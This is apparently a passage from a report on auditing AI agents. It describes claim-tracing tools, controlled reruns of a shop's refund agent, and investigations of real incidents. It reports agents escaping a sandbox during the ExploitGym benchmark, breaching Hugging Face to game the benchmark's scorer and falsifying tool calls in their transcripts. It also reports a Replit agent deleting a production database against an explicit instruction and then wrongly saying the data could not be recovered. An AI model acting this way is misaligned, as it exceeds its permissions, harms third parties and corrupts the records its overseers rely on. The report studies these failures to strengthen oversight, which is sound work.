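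The best-performing method on Who&When identifies the wrong step almost half the time. That is accurate enough to help a person decide where to start reading, but not to assign blame. DeFA also has to infer from the text which step used which result, and state-transfer records would supply many of those links directly.

### From a claim back to its evidence

An auditor often starts from a statement and wants to know what supports it. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that traces this support for coding and data-analysis agents. Ordinary code first copies the session's messages, tool calls and results into records. A model then groups the records into pieces of work, such as one command with its output, and those pieces into phases such as inspecting, executing and validating. The model also adds typed links, which record that a step "uses" or "produces" a file, a change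 is "checked_by" a test, or a result "supports" a claim.

For the refund agent, the claim "we have sent you 240 euros" would link to the receipt for payment p-66102. The claim "you don't need to pay the postage" should link to a passage in the refund policy. If that link were missing, a reviewer would know that the problem was with this claim.

Kim and colleagues stress that the layer of records deserves more trust than the layer of groups and links. The records are copies of what happened, while the groups and links are a model's interpretation, so a "supports" link may lead to a passage that provides no support. Reviewers can open the original record behind each link and see how the model built the graph. The evidence for LEDGER is two example sessions, one on air-quality data and one on code. They show that the graphs are readable, but not that reviewers catch more mistakes with them.

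All of this requires a log. If somebody has copied the agents' text into a report and lost the log, the only remaining evidence may be the signals that Nian and colleagues' method embeds in each agent's word choices as it writes. The method got more than 80% of single tokens right, but when all agent identities were removed, it correctly attributed only 21.5 to 24.5% of the text at the level of whole agents. Other methods scored between 0 and about 4%. The token-level and agent-level results use different measures, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but a method that is wrong about three-quarters of the time can't support an accusation.

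### Changing one input and running again

Reading a log can't show whether the agent would have made the same promise under different conditions. The hint experiments and the cache study addressed this kind of question by changing one thing and comparing the results. The shop can do the same in the free-postage case.

Suppose the agent's memory contained the note "she gets free postage", a distorted version of something the customer once claimed. The shop suspects this note, but it also suspects "Be generous with loyal customers", the old line in the prompt. A test could go like this:

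1. The shop rebuilds the release from its manifest and takes the recorded input from just before the promise.
2. It prepares altered versions. In one, a neutral note of the same length replaces the suspicious one, so that a change in length can't explain the result.
3. It runs every version 200 times in alternating order, so that any change at the provider affects all of them about equally.
4. A reader who doesn't know which version produced a reply decides whether it promises free postage.

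The results might look like this:

| Version | Promises in 200 runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded input | 62 | 31% |
| Neutral note | 8 | 4% |
| "Be generous" deleted | 58 | 29% |
| Both changes | 6 | 3% |

Replacing the note lowers the rate by 27 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 20 to 34. Deleting the old line lowers it by 2 points, which could easily be chance, since the interval runs from about −7 to 11. The last row shows the two changes together because, if either the note or the line had been enough to produce the promise, only removing both would have revealed their effect.

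About 31 of every 100 runs with the note contain the promise, compared with about 4 of every 100 without it. At least 27 of those 31 promises, or 87%, therefore depended on the note. If the October run was typical of those 31, its reply probably would not have contained the promise without the note.

That "if" includes several assumptions the shop can't check. The provider may have changed its infrastructure, and the original run may have used a cache that the rerun lacks. The shop can check whether the recorded input produces the promise at all. If 300 runs produce none, the rate is probably below 1%, and the shop can conclude only that the promise was a rare slip or that conditions were different in October. It couldn't then test the effect of removing an input, because the rate would already be close to zero.

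Testing many possible causes can also produce false positives. If the shop tests 20 inputs that have no effect, on average one will look significant at the 5% level. It should therefore choose the inputs it suspects before testing, or confirm a surprising result with new runs.

With a clear result, the shop would know what to repair: it could delete the note, look for similar ones in other customers' memories, and rerun the test with the new release. The result wouldn't explain how the note produces its effect inside the model. It also couldn't settle whether "don't worry about the postage" was a promise under R2, because the reader had to decide that before anyone could count.

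## What the records showed in real incidents

Investigators of real incidents have had to use whatever logs existed, rather than records chosen for the purpose. The best-documented case comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but hundreds of agents exchanged messages through an internal package store, a server that supplies software to the test machines. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

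### How two investigations became one

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, an LLM-based system for sorting security alerts flagged the intrusion. The company could tell that agents had carried it out, but not whose they were or which model they used. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

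On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual account activity on the company's own network. The alert didn't concern the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier. Responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials.

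Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because its attacker had stolen them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes this as the moment when OpenAI realised that the two incidents were one. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

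This connection came nine days after the first confirmed access to Hugging Face's systems. Both companies had logs of the attack. The logs had no shared identifier like the shop's act-90417, but the stolen credentials happened to serve as one.

### What the figures count

The published figures look inconsistent because they are counts of different things. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the totals from a detailed timeline that Hugging Face published on 27 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers the agents' side. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

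| Figure | What it covers | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| About 4.5 days | From the first action that Hugging Face recovered, on 9 July, to the last, on 13 July | Hugging Face |
| About 2.5 days | The time the agents spent inside Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face |
| About 17,600 actions | Actions recovered from the agents' logs on an outside machine | Hugging Face |
| Over 70,000 messages and files | Posts on the agents' main message board inside OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
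| About 1,200 agents | Agents that used the board | Wijk and colleagues |
| About 700 agents | Those that took part in the attack | Wijk and colleagues |

The shorter duration appears in a passage of the timeline that skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. This duration fits OpenAI's list of events, in which a Hugging Face server first disclosed internal data about 2.4 days before the last recovered action. The agents spent the first two days reaching the internet and preparing.

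Actions and messages can't be added together, because an agent might run one command and then write several posts about it. Hugging Face also describes a single agent where the METR investigation found hundreds, probably because Hugging Face worked from the logs of one machine that many agents shared.

The companies' accounts still differ on when the agents first ran commands with full rights on that machine. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the consultancy noze, puts this at 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI's list puts the first command there at 08:30 and the first confirmed full rights at 11:34. The companies may have found different commands, or one of them may have the time wrong.

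### Which records survived

The shared machine was a sandbox that a cloud company's customer had rented. While Hugging Face was stopping the attack, it retrieved some of the agents' logs from this sandbox and matched them with its own. The agents had encrypted much of what they sent. According to noze, a plain search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and Hugging Face had to decode the traffic to find the rest.

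Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI gave them a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' written reasoning. To estimate how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some transcripts ended early, and others had lost recent steps when the agent's machine was reset.

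The transcripts recorded when each run started and ended, but not when each action happened. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the action times in the time available. The investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Because most of the times are estimates, the order of events is less certain than it would be if every record had a timestamp.

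The earlier messages were also missing from their data. OpenAI had started a new, empty package store on 6 July, and Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before that date. OpenAI copied the new board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights on the server that held it. The investigators found no sign that an agent had succeeded in deleting messages, but they couldn't rule it out. An append-only copy outside the agents' reach would have shown whether any messages had been deleted.

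In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, agents had falsified tool calls, so the transcript showed one command when a different one had run. Wijk and colleagues found only small tests that were easy to recognise, but they point out that better falsifications would have been harder to detect.

OpenAI reported the same day that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Both statements can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts that the investigators received, and OpenAI doesn't say whether they do. Wijk and colleagues' finding is better supported because they give a specific example, an output that the recorded command could not have produced. A hash chain would not have exposed the false entries.

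### Models as readers

There were too many logs for anyone to read unaided. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face estimated that the analysis took hours instead of days.

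METR's team had similar trouble with filters until OpenAI switched them off for the investigation. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the team had GPT-5.6 Sol agents read them, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis but made serious mistakes. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described a malicious code change that had been submitted under a harmless-looking description, but didn't make clear that it was deceptive.

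GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation and ran about 5% of the agents involved. Wijk and colleagues noticed that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose. They checked samples by hand, but these were hard to interpret without a lot of context. As with automated methods for finding the step that went wrong, the results can guide a human reader but can't replace one. The shop should investigate its refund agent with a different model from the one that runs it.

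### What the records show about motive

Hugging Face had a record of what the agents did but not their reasoning. It inferred that they were trying to steal the benchmark's solutions, because the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with ExploitGym and a similar benchmark. OpenAI (2026) gave the same explanation in its first statement, on 21 July. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

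Wijk and colleagues read the agents' reasoning and messages and concluded instead that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers. But they also wrote that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained in the wrong way. In fact, OpenAI had not turned on any such check.

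This explanation is more convincing than theft of the answers, because stealing them would have gained the agents little. The actions alone could not have shown which motive was right, since the five datasets fit either one. Written reasoning can leave out what drove a decision, as the experiments with hints showed, but here the messages support it, because hundreds of other agents read them and acted on them. The evidence is still weaker than it looks, since a model selected many of the passages that people read. OpenAI's August report still describes the attack as a search for solutions.

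### Why earlier alerts did not stop it

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face:

| Date | What people or tools noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported a scan of the internal network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the test need not stop |
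| 5 July | An alert followed an outage of the package store | Staff found that agents had taken control of the store, rebuilt it and restarted the tests on 7 July |

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, and staff correctly identified its source. The log, the alert and the first diagnosis all worked, but the people who understood the alert did not get the test stopped. OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for incidents did not grasp the significance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem. It had closed one route, but two days later the agents created another board by a different method.

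The records were also ambiguous. Many test runs used the same credentials for the package store, so its access log couldn't show which agent had done what, as with the shop's shared account `refunds-service`. A test of hacking skills is bound to produce suspicious traffic, which may have made the scan look normal. According to SANS's *SEC536*, Hugging Face later rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure because it couldn't distinguish leftover benchmark code from real malware.

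According to noze, several security tools at Hugging Face produced signals during the attack, but the system did not raise their severity as it should have. About 44% of the recovered actions happened on a single Saturday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

OpenAI says its current monitoring, in which a model reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after learning what to look for. An earlier alert would also have achieved little if staff had responded as they did in June. A second change addresses this more directly by expecting responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. G1 similarly refuses a payment when a fact is missing.

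### Incidents that took months to surface

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The delay of three to four months includes the time taken both to discover the breaches and to announce them. The first failure was a mismatch between the intended test environment and the real one. A release manifest generated automatically from the tests' actual settings could have exposed the mistake if somebody had compared it with the plan.

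In September, OpenAI reported that an agent had accessed an Australian Medicare portal, part of the country's public health insurance system, in June. The company had learned of the access only in August. Some trace of it must have survived for OpenAI to find out, but about two months passed before anyone recognised what that trace meant. Logs kept for only 30 days would have been deleted by then, while the refund agent's full prompts, which the shop keeps for six months, would still have been available.

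### A deleted database

It can be just as hard to establish what happened in an ordinary failure if the main evidence is the agent's own account. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted the application's production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives.

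Lemkin had a record of his conversation with the agent and published parts of it. The record contained his instruction, the agent's admission that it had ignored the instruction, and its statement that a rollback could not restore the data. He tried the rollback himself, and it worked. The agent was wrong about whether the data could be recovered, which mattered most to him, and he could learn this only from the database system.

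The failed link was between the requirement and its enforcement. Lemkin's freeze was only stated in a conversation, like P1 without G1, and no gate kept the agent from the live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones, which puts the rule in code.

### Access without an audit entry

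In August 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio reported a gap in the audit log of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's documents. When Copilot summarised a file for an employee, the log normally recorded that it had accessed the file, but this entry could be missing if the reply contained no link to the file. Korman found the gap by comparing his requests to Copilot with the log.

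Microsoft fixed the fault that month. Korman said the company told him it did not plan to notify customers. Another security researcher, Michael Bargury, had described the problem a year earlier, so companies may have relied on incomplete logs for at least a year.

In this case the audit trail failed at the first step, recording the action. Suppose an employee left for a competitor in spring 2025, and her former employer searched the log for a confidential price list. If it found no entry, it could not tell whether she had never asked Copilot about the list or had received a summary without a link. The shop can look for such gaps by having its agent perform a known set of actions every week and checking that each one appears in the log.

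### Incidents that stay invisible

In three of these cases, someone outside the company that ran the system supplied a decisive piece of evidence. Hugging Face recognised the stolen credentials, Lemkin tried the rollback, and Korman tested the audit log. The published cases probably overstate the role of outsiders, though, because when a company discovers a problem alone, the public usually hears of it only if the company chooses to report it.

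The cases also can't show how often agents cause harm, since nobody has published the total number of runs or the number of incidents that companies didn't disclose. They can't show how often a good log or a gate prevented an incident either, because prevented incidents seldom make the news. METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the findings.

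When outside investigators need a company's invitation, the company decides which of its records they can read, so even a disclosed incident is only partly visible. OpenAI set the period that Wijk and colleagues could examine, excluded its own response from their questions and could remove non-public information from their report, *Brief independent investigation*. They say the removals did not affect their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy called the terms extremely restrictive and asked for the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have. The investigators answer that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting anyone in.
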